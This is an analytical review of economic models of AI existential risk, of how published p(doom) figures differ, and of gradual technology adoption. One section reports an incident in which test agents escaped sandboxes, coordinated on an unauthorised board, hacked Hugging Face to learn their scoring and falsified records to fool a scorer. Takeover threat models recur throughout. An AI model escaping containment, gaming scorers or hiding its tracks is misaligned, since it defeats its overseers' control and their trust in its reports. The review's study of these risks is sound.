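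| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | The same, if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

Stronger curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the tiny limits come from combining it with an implausibly high value of life. This weakens the conclusion that transformative AI must be almost completely safe.

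Researchers also disagree about whether γ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner rely on estimates of how people deal with ordinary financial risk and spread their consumption over time. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari's conference slides on Jones's 2025 paper, instead uses evidence on how the value people put on their lives changes with income. That value rises by about 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. With γ in that range, utility has no upper limit. With γ = 0.7 and the growth and discount rates used above, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty.

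Growiec and Prettner caution that nobody knows whether attitudes to ordinary financial risk carry over to the risk of human extinction. They also point out that a few unusually bold company leaders may make the decision for everyone else.

### Survival without control

A takeover by a misaligned AI might leave people alive but permanently powerless. Growiec and Prettner mention this outcome several times and compare it to life as zoo animals, but they include it in *p*(doom) and give it the same value as extinction, 0. They also describe an AI that stops working and leaves people to rebuild with primitive technology. They say this outcome might not be an existential threat, but they don't calculate its value.

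The model's best outcome also involves a loss of control, because people can't overrule the aligned AI either. In the model, the value of that future depends only on consumption. If powerlessness is bad in itself, abundance should be worth less than the 100 percent in the table. Otherwise, a future in which survivors keep a decent standard of living under a misaligned AI should be worth much more than 0.

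To estimate the size of the mistake, the next table assigns these survivors a value of their own, using the paper's formulas and the same growth and discount rates as before. The middle column shows the highest probability of the outcome that a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept. The last column shows the share of consumption that a planner with γ = 1 would give up every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of the outcome.

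| Bad outcome | Highest acceptable probability, γ = 1.5 | Willingness to pay to remove a 10% chance, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction, or disempowerment valued at 0 | 0.28% | 87.5% |
| Extinction after 50 years | 1.2% | 55% |
| Disempowerment with half of today's utility | 0.56% | 79% |
| Disempowerment with all of today's utility | 73% | 63% |

The last row describes people who keep today's standard of living forever and don't mind being powerless. The planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a 73 percent chance of this, because missing out on abundance hardly matters when utility is near its limit. This figure stays the same if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so it doesn't depend on the choice of subsistence level. But if powerlessness halves people's utility, the acceptable probability falls below 1 percent. If powerlessness makes life worse than death, the planner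 would accept less risk of it than of immediate extinction.

The two planners also disagree about which outcome is worse. With γ = 1.5, extinction after 50 years is much worse than permanent stagnation at today's standard of living. With γ = 1, stagnation is worse, because it rules out the 50 years of abundance. Ranking these outcomes by severity therefore requires choosing γ, and including disempowerment in the ranking requires deciding how much to value control over the future.

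Lashkari asks a similar question about Jones's models, which have only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe. AI might cause mass unemployment, concentrate economic and political power in a few hands, or deprive people of meaningful work without killing anyone. People could reverse some of these harms, so a model that included such harms would need a probability of recovery as well as a value for the loss.

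### What safety spending would buy

When consumption grows by 30 percent a year in this model, giving up 87.5 percent of it every year puts people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, although the first few years would be very hard. That percentage is the most that complete safety would be worth. It doesn't show that anyone could buy complete safety, or how much a smaller sum would reduce the risk.

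Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. Even if *p*₃ and *p*₄ are each 1 percent, their planner with γ = 1 would pay 25 percent of consumption a year to remove both risks. Jones's figure of 15.8 percent is more practical because it accounts for diminishing returns, but it comes from a model with only one risk to spend money on.

Neither model lets safety spending affect each kind of disaster separately. Suppose an AI takeover is certain and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 10 percent, so that *p*(doom) is 19 percent. One research programme would halve the chance that the AI is misaligned from the start, and another would halve the chance that it later resists correction. The table uses γ = 1, and its last column gives the equivalent catastrophe probability on a scale where abundance is the best outcome and immediate extinction is the worst.

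| | *p*(doom) | Equivalent catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 19% | 13.5% |
| Halve *p*₃ | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Halve *p*₄ | 14.5% | 11.7% |

Both programmes reduce *p*(doom) by the same amount, but halving *p*₃ is worth nearly three times as much, because it prevents extinctions that would happen 50 years earlier. Correction research would still be the better use of money if its reduction cost less than about a third as much.

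The value of one programme also depends on the dangers that remain. If extinction were certain after 50 years anyway, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth about 38 percent less than if the future were safe, since it would save only those 50 years. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue more generally that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in avoiding it. Jones's 2025 model gives the opposite result over the range in the table, where doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP. In that model, the danger comes only once, and everyone who survives it has a safe future.

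The two budgets may also be hard to separate in practice. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. For example, a rule that delays a launch until engineers can correct the system would reduce *p*₄ but also postpone the growth that these models count as the main benefit.

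## What people mean when they state a probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner chose several sets of probabilities for their tree of outcomes to match what well-known researchers have said about p(doom). Such statements can give the same number for different events, as four estimates of about 10 percent from 2026 show.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company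 Anthropic. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board.

| Who gave the figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | AI progress is rapid up to 2030 |
| Median language model | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None stated | None stated |
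| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | No proper safeguards |
| Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Within a year | Higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down |

Someone who gave both the panel's event and Hubinger's a 10 percent probability under the same conditions would have to believe that any AI catastrophe this century that kills a tenth of humanity will kill everyone within ten years.

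### From fifty deaths to extinction

The 2026 panel estimated the chances of two sizes of disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public said 35 percent. The median expert gave much lower figures for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

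| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts consider the smaller event between 12 and 62 times as likely as the larger one to happen by 2050. The panel's published forecasts stop at the death of a tenth of humanity, and the best evidence on the step from there to extinction is older.

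The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives their median forecasts for AI.

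| | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | AI causes extinction | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 0.4% | 5 |

The experts' probabilities are at least six times the superforecasters', but the two groups' ratios of catastrophe to extinction are similar. When extinction is subtracted from the wider category, a catastrophe that leaves survivors is three times as likely as extinction for the experts and four times as likely for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, so they may differ from the ratio a typical participant had in mind.

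A modeller can use these figures to start calculating an equivalent catastrophe probability, *q*. For the experts, *q* is 3 percent plus 9 percent times the share of value that the lesser catastrophe destroys. Jones's planner, who adds up individual lives, would set that share at about a tenth if a tenth of people died, making *q* 3.9 percent. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future and thinks civilisation would never recover would set it near 1, and *q* would approach 12 percent. For the superforecasters, the same two assumptions give 0.56 and 2 percent. We can't tell from the tournament's death tolls which assumption is right, because a world that has lost a tenth of its people might recover within decades or never.

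The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well, so their record doesn't show which group to believe either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* includes recovery in its definition of catastrophe. Its 22 participants disagreed about AI and tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that killed billions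 would not count if several million people survived in a rich economy run by AI. Because the definition requires the loss to be permanent, these estimates don't show how likely people are to recover from a given disaster.

### What AI researchers were answering

The most widely quoted figure, 5 percent, comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers completed. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

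Either the median or the mean could be the right input for a model. The median describes a typical researcher, and the mean is the probability for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. One example in the LessWrong comparison of racing with a mutual pause has a threshold of 10 percent, which is above the median and below the mean.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the question. They also asked everyone about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 10 percent for one of these four questions and 5 percent for the other three. Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 percent for that version. Either respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little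 attention to the time limit.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question, but AI Impacts' main defence is about who took part. About 15 percent of the researchers it contacted responded, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It doesn't show how people would have answered if the survey had offered a wider choice of disasters.

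The question also combines outcomes that can differ in severity. In a February 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction alone below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived in it. In the earlier extension of Growiec and Prettner's model, the acceptable probability of disempowerment ranged from below 1 percent to 73 percent, depending on how much people minded it. A modeller can't tell from a combined figure which part of that range applies.

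Kauk's language models answered the same question as the 1,321 researchers, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Their agreement adds little evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Christiano's three figures from 2023

The same person can give very different probabilities for different kinds of doom. In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for three events:

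- A 22 percent chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people govern the world. Of this, 15 points came from systems that people build and 7 from systems that AI builds later.
- A 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- A 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years.

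The events overlap, so adding the three figures would count some futures more than once. Christiano gives enough detail to divide the futures into outcomes that don't overlap.

| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but an irreversibly worse future | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Neither | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

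The 9 percent covers causes such as a more destructive war. The 15 percent covers failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments during a period of very fast change. Christiano described all these numbers as rough guesses that could change from one day to the next.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses an identity that makes the overlap easier to see. If *E* is a permanent loss for humanity and *C* is a particular catastrophe, then

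P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

If *C* means that most people die, Christiano's 46 percent probability of irreversible loss is the sum of 20 percent with mass death and 26 percent without it. A question only about deaths, such as the 2026 panel's catastrophe question, would miss more than half of that probability.

A modeller still has to value each outcome. If mass death counts as total loss, a takeover that most people survive destroys half of all value, and the other irreversible failures destroy a quarter, the equivalent catastrophe probability is 20 + 5.5 + 3.75, or about 29 percent. Christiano gave no such values, and other choices could give anything from 20 to 46 percent if mass death remains a total loss.

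Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* contains a similar guess, that a takeover would in expectation kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Both are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they describe severity separately from the probability of takeover, which a model with several outcomes requires.

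### How the figures change on the way into a model

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's 46 percent directly after a survey's estimate of extinction risk, although it warns that definitions of doom vary. Growiec and Prettner give Christiano's p(doom) as about 50 percent. Every path to doom in their formula passes through an AI takeover, so the comparable figure is his 2023 estimate of 22 percent for takeover. They also describe the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes unrecoverable decline.

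Whether the mistake about Christiano matters depends on the planner's utility function. With a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse the AI at either 22 or 50 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept at most a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, and so would go ahead at 22 percent but not at 50.

### The 2026 warning

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that no one can stop them (lecture quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they survived.

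Wells nevertheless wrote in the article's subtitle that AI will probably kill most of us. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, leads with another remark from the lecture, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This remark ranks causes of death, so it doesn't imply a probability above one half. An accident with a 25 percent chance of killing someone would be the most likely cause if no other single cause reached 25 percent.

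In 2026 Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. The 22 percent from 2023 is not directly comparable, because it assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Christiano also said in 2023 that without any such effort, the chance of a takeover by AI systems built by people would be about 50 percent instead of 15. That condition is closer to the 2026 one, though not identical, and the two probabilities are about the same. The clearer change is that the estimate now covers three years, when before it had no calendar deadline.

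The one-year and three-year figures can't be combined into a hazard rate either. A constant risk of 10 percent a year would come to about 27 percent over three years, well below the three-year figure of about 50 percent. Part of the difference may be that Christiano expects much of the danger to come later. But only the one-year figure is conditional on some precautions.

### Whether AGI arrives and how people respond

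A forecast can include the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI, or it can be conditional on somebody building it. If someone thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it arrives, the overall probability is 5 percent. A race model in which some team always finishes should use the 10 percent figure. Growiec and Prettner's tree has a separate probability for the arrival of transformative AI, so using the 5 percent figure at a later branch would count the uncertainty about arrival twice.

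Survey questions differ in whether they assume a certain level of AI capability. AI Impacts asked about extremely bad outcomes on the assumption that AI can outperform people at every task, and 38 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The question about extinction or disempowerment does not include that assumption.

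A stated probability can also include how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard survey that added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the added word explains.

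In a race model, developers' safety levels determine the risk. A forecast that already includes their precautions corresponds to the model's result, so a modeller who uses it as the risk before precautions will count the precautions twice. Christiano avoids this problem by giving two figures, 50 percent with no effort and 15 percent with realistic effort. In Jones's spending formula, these figures would imply that effort can remove at least 70 percent of the risk. We couldn't use them to work out how effective each dollar is, because Christiano gave no cost for the effort. They also cover only takeover, so we can't infer from them whether the same work would make war or a permanent dystopia less likely.

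The 2026 panel's forecasts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The slow-progress forecast is for worlds in which progress happens to be slow, perhaps because the technology proves difficult, so the comparison doesn't estimate what deliberately slowing down would achieve. A government that forced developers to wait could create a different world, in which powerful methods are already known and rivals are tempted to use them in secret.

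Some forecasters on the panel also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a small disaster makes a later large one less likely, and a model that treats disasters as independent will overstate the risk of the largest. The published medians don't show how strong this effect is.

None of this matters for a decision that would be the same under every reading. In Marcus's *p(doom)*, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student, suggests first working out which probabilities would change a decision, and refining the estimate only if the plausible range crosses one of them. Suppose extinction is 99 times as bad as winning the race is good. The threshold for a pause in the LessWrong comparison is then 1 percent. The tournament experts' *q* of 3.9 to 12 percent is above that threshold whether or not the world recovers from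 a lesser catastrophe. The superforecasters' *q* is below it, at 0.56 percent, if the lesser catastrophe destroys a tenth of all value, and above it, at 2 percent, if the damage is total and permanent. For anyone who trusts the superforecasters, the decision therefore depends on the chance of recovery.

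## Damage that can be undone: adopting a technology while learning about its harms

How fast people adopt a technology affects how much damage it can do and how easily they can give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy with many sectors, such as education, banking and the media, should adopt a new technology. Each sector can use an old, safe technology or the new one, which improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses.

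If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage each year, and more capable technology does more damage. These sectors then try to switch back. Each fails with probability η (eta), which measures irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that can't get rid of language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

A planner can limit the damage from a catastrophe by limiting how many sectors use the technology, but this doesn't change the probability that the catastrophe happens. That probability is therefore the same under every policy, so it can't help the planner choose one.

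### What people learn while nothing goes wrong

At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Let *p* be the probability that one is. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ (lambda) a year. As long as nothing happens, *p* falls at the rate

λ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In their numerical example, *p* starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. Imagine 100 such worlds, 20 of which will eventually have a disaster. After 20 years, about 7.4 of those 20 have not yet had one, and the other 80 worlds are safe. Someone who has seen 20 years without a disaster should therefore put *p* at 7.4/87.4, or 8.4 percent.

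The hazard rate is *p* × λ, so it falls from 1 percent a year to about 0.4 percent over the same period. It falls because people have become more confident that the technology was never dangerous, not because anyone has made it safer.

### Why adoption should be gradual

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

yearly gain in output > *p* × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

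A stuck sector loses everything the old technology would have produced from then on, and also suffers any damage beyond the new technology's output. As years pass without a disaster, *p* falls and the technology improves, so the condition becomes easier to meet. Sectors with little potential for damage should switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and that yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. With η at 0.5, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years. The table uses their formula to show how the dates change with η.

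| Chance of being unable to switch back, η | First sector adopts after | Last sector adopts after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 0 years |
| 0.1 | 6 years | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 43 years |
| 1 | 25 years | 53 years |

In every row, the probability of disaster is 20 percent. If every sector could switch back at once, that probability wouldn't matter at all.

The 20 percent is little more than a guess. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a survey's median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk to include lesser misuses as well. But the damage in their example is far milder than extinction, and the survey contains no estimate for harms of that size.

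A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, the first sector should switch after 9 years instead of 18, but the last should wait 59 years instead of 43. The longer wait makes sense because damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a planner who expects enormous benefits in the distant future loses relatively little by waiting a few more years. This holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

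### When companies adopt too quickly

A company that ignores part of the harm to society will switch too early. In one of the paper's examples, each company counts only the square root of the damage, so companies in a sector where the damage would be 5 act as if it would be about 2.2. The last sector then switches after about 31 years instead of 43.

Companies can also adopt a technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which might then be among the first to use it.

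A government could correct both problems with a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm that the sector's companies ignore. The tax is higher where switching back is harder, so two sectors facing the same probability of disaster can need very different taxes. With the numbers above, the most dangerous sector would at first pay about 99 percent of its output, while the least dangerous would pay nothing.

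A single tax for all sectors works perfectly only if the uses that are worst for society are also worst for the companies involved. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the most harmful uses until enough time has passed without a disaster. They prove that if companies ignore part of the harm in every sector, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. Regulators would need to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, an assumption that also underlies the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses.

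### When people learn only by using the technology

In this model, people learn about harms just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

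This example applies his set-up to invented numbers. A technology produces a benefit of 1 per period and has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 5 per period, for a net loss of 4. There are two periods, which count equally. Society can use the technology immediately or wait one period while researchers run tests that would detect half of all harmful technologies.

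If everyone uses the technology now, the expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, and everyone learns whether it is harmful. If they can withdraw it, they keep it only when it is safe, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If they can't, the second period is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The tests miss half of the harmful cases, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

| Choice in the first period | Technology can be withdrawn | Technology can't be withdrawn |
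|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | **0.8** | 0 |
| Use it in half the economy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wait and test | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| Reject it for good | 0 | 0 |

At the same 20 percent risk, it is better to use the technology everywhere in one case and to wait in the other. If withdrawal fails with probability η, using the technology everywhere is worth 0.8 × (1 − η), which is more than waiting is worth when η is below 50 percent.

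If the tests were useless, waiting would have no benefit, and it would be best to use an irreversible technology in half the economy. Gans mainly argues that learning by doing can favour faster adoption. With these benefits and damages, someone who expected to learn nothing would use the technology if its chance of being harmful were below 20 percent. Learning by doing raises this limit to 33 percent if people can withdraw the technology.

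If they can't, learning pulls in both directions. Someone who puts the risk at 15 percent should start with 71 percent of the economy instead of all of it, to avoid being stuck everywhere. Someone who puts it at 22 percent should start with 44 percent instead of none, because good news would make full use worthwhile later. Above about 23 percent, even a trial isn't worth the risk. (These figures come from the payoffs in the January 2024 draft, since two of the formulas it derives from them contain slips.)

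Whether it is more realistic to learn about a harm in the laboratory or through use depends on the harm. Laboratories can test a drug or a building material before anyone sells it. Gans doubts that laboratory tests could predict how a new social media algorithm will change behaviour once millions of people use it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he therefore recommended small experiments instead of a pause. But a small experiment may also miss a harm that only large-scale use reveals.

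### Pilots, lock-in and speed limits

A small trial can be informative. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how a single company adopts AI, distinguishes between what the company learns in a pilot and what it learns in full deployment. Even a small pilot can be valuable if the company designs it to produce lessons that still apply when it changes its AI model. In the irreversible case above, suppose a trial in a tenth of the economy were as likely to reveal harm as use in half of it. The trial would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.2, because far fewer people would be stuck with the technology if the trial revealed harm.

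The length of a trial matters too, because η may not be constant. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) simulates people who lose skills while they rely on AI and then find it harder to work without it. If skills adapt over about five weeks, the tipping point, where adoption stays high in half of the simulations, comes after roughly four months. These timings are only illustrative, but if η rises with use, a trial that is easy to reverse at first can become permanent before anyone decides to keep the technology.

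*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it, and cares less about harm, or more about gains, than society does. The company may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how far the technology can expand in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives.

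They prove that this cap leaves society at least as well off, on average, as it would be if the regulator controlled the technology directly. The company is keener to expand than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. But the model includes only one company, so it doesn't show whether the cap would survive a race between countries.

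### A failure that people survived and studied

Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. The next month, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

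Hugging Face could repair most of the damage from the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that staff found no evidence of tampering with public models. Staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. But some of the harm may be permanent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting it there wouldn't remove any copies others had made.

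The investigations also produced information that nobody had before:

- Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had expected the opposite.
- Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.
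- OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious the agents' activity was. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone notices a disaster at once, so a year without one is good evidence of safety. At OpenAI, weeks without an alarm were much weaker evidence, because the people in charge hadn't heard about the warning signs.

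OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its main safety document, partly because its next system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI therefore slowed down, at least for a few weeks, whereas Tan's model of a race implies that a warning about the size of a disaster wouldn't slow anyone down.

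A model in which nothing follows a disaster can't represent any of this. If the modeller counts the break-in as a disaster, its value is 0 and there is no later period in which to use the lessons. If the modeller counts it as a success, there is nothing to learn from.

Suppose a company launches two systems, each with a 20 percent chance of a serious failure. People would survive a failure of the first system but not of the second. A model that treats either failure as a catastrophe gives a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. The correct figure is 20 percent if the company learns nothing from a first failure. If what it learns would cut the second system's risk to 5 percent, the figure is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percent.

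### Whether the lessons would carry over

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that survivable failures may not teach people enough to control artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. He accepts that people learn from earlier systems, but argues that the first system able to kill everyone would differ from all of them, and that if it did kill everyone, nobody could try again.

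His examples come from space flight and war. NASA lost its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite what engineers had learned from earlier probes. France used the lessons of the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. Germany went through a gap that French commanders, misled by experience, had considered hard to cross. If a first failure in the example above created similar false confidence and doubled the second system's risk to 40 percent, the catastrophe probability would rise to 24 percent, higher than if nobody had learned anything.

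*On first critical tries in AI alignment* is more hopeful, because researchers might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that, and because people sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in similar enough but less dangerous situations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, several commenters concluded that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. The historical cases can't settle this, since the moon landing succeeded and the Mars Observer was lost.

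The Hugging Face incident provides evidence for both sides. Researchers learned from it how large groups of agents can cooperate against their instructions, while people could still shut the agents down. But the agents were also looking for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, but the same methods could mislead human investigators.

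Yudkowsky describes a similar problem with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which engineers could repair from Earth by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, fears that future agents could hide their tracks better, so there may not be another warning as clear as that attack. More capable systems could then be harder to withdraw, and people could be less likely to notice that they need to withdraw them. In the two-period example, a harmful technology that did no visible damage in the first period would stay in use in the second, even if people could have withdrawn it at any time.

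## Whether stopping ends the danger: a growth model and two racing games

If every AI company stopped work on new systems tomorrow, the transition risk from new experiments would end, but the state risk from existing systems would remain because people could still misuse them. Moving faster shortens the time people are exposed to a state risk. A government that knows only the total probability of catastrophe therefore can't tell whether to speed up or slow down development.

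Trammell and Aschenbrenner study both kinds of risk in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They object to earlier models in which stagnation carries no risk, and they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. They define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so every catastrophe in their model is equally severe and none allows recovery.

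### How faster growth shortens exposure

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Then

cumulative hazard = sum over technology levels of (hazard rate at that level) × (time spent there)

Doubling the speed of development halves the time spent at every level, so it also halves the cumulative hazard.

For example, suppose technology passes through a stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and then a stage with 0.5 percent, each lasting 40 years, after which the danger ends. The cumulative hazard is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, and the catastrophe probability is 21 percent. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 20 years and the probability falls to 11 percent. But over the next 40 years, doubling the speed raises the probability from 4 to 11 percent, because people reach the more dangerous stage sooner. Someone watching the hazard rate climb could easily conclude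 that growth was making the world less safe overall.

If technology stops advancing at any level where the hazard is above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster. However, if the hazard never falls towards zero at any level of technology, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, and faster growth only makes it happen sooner.

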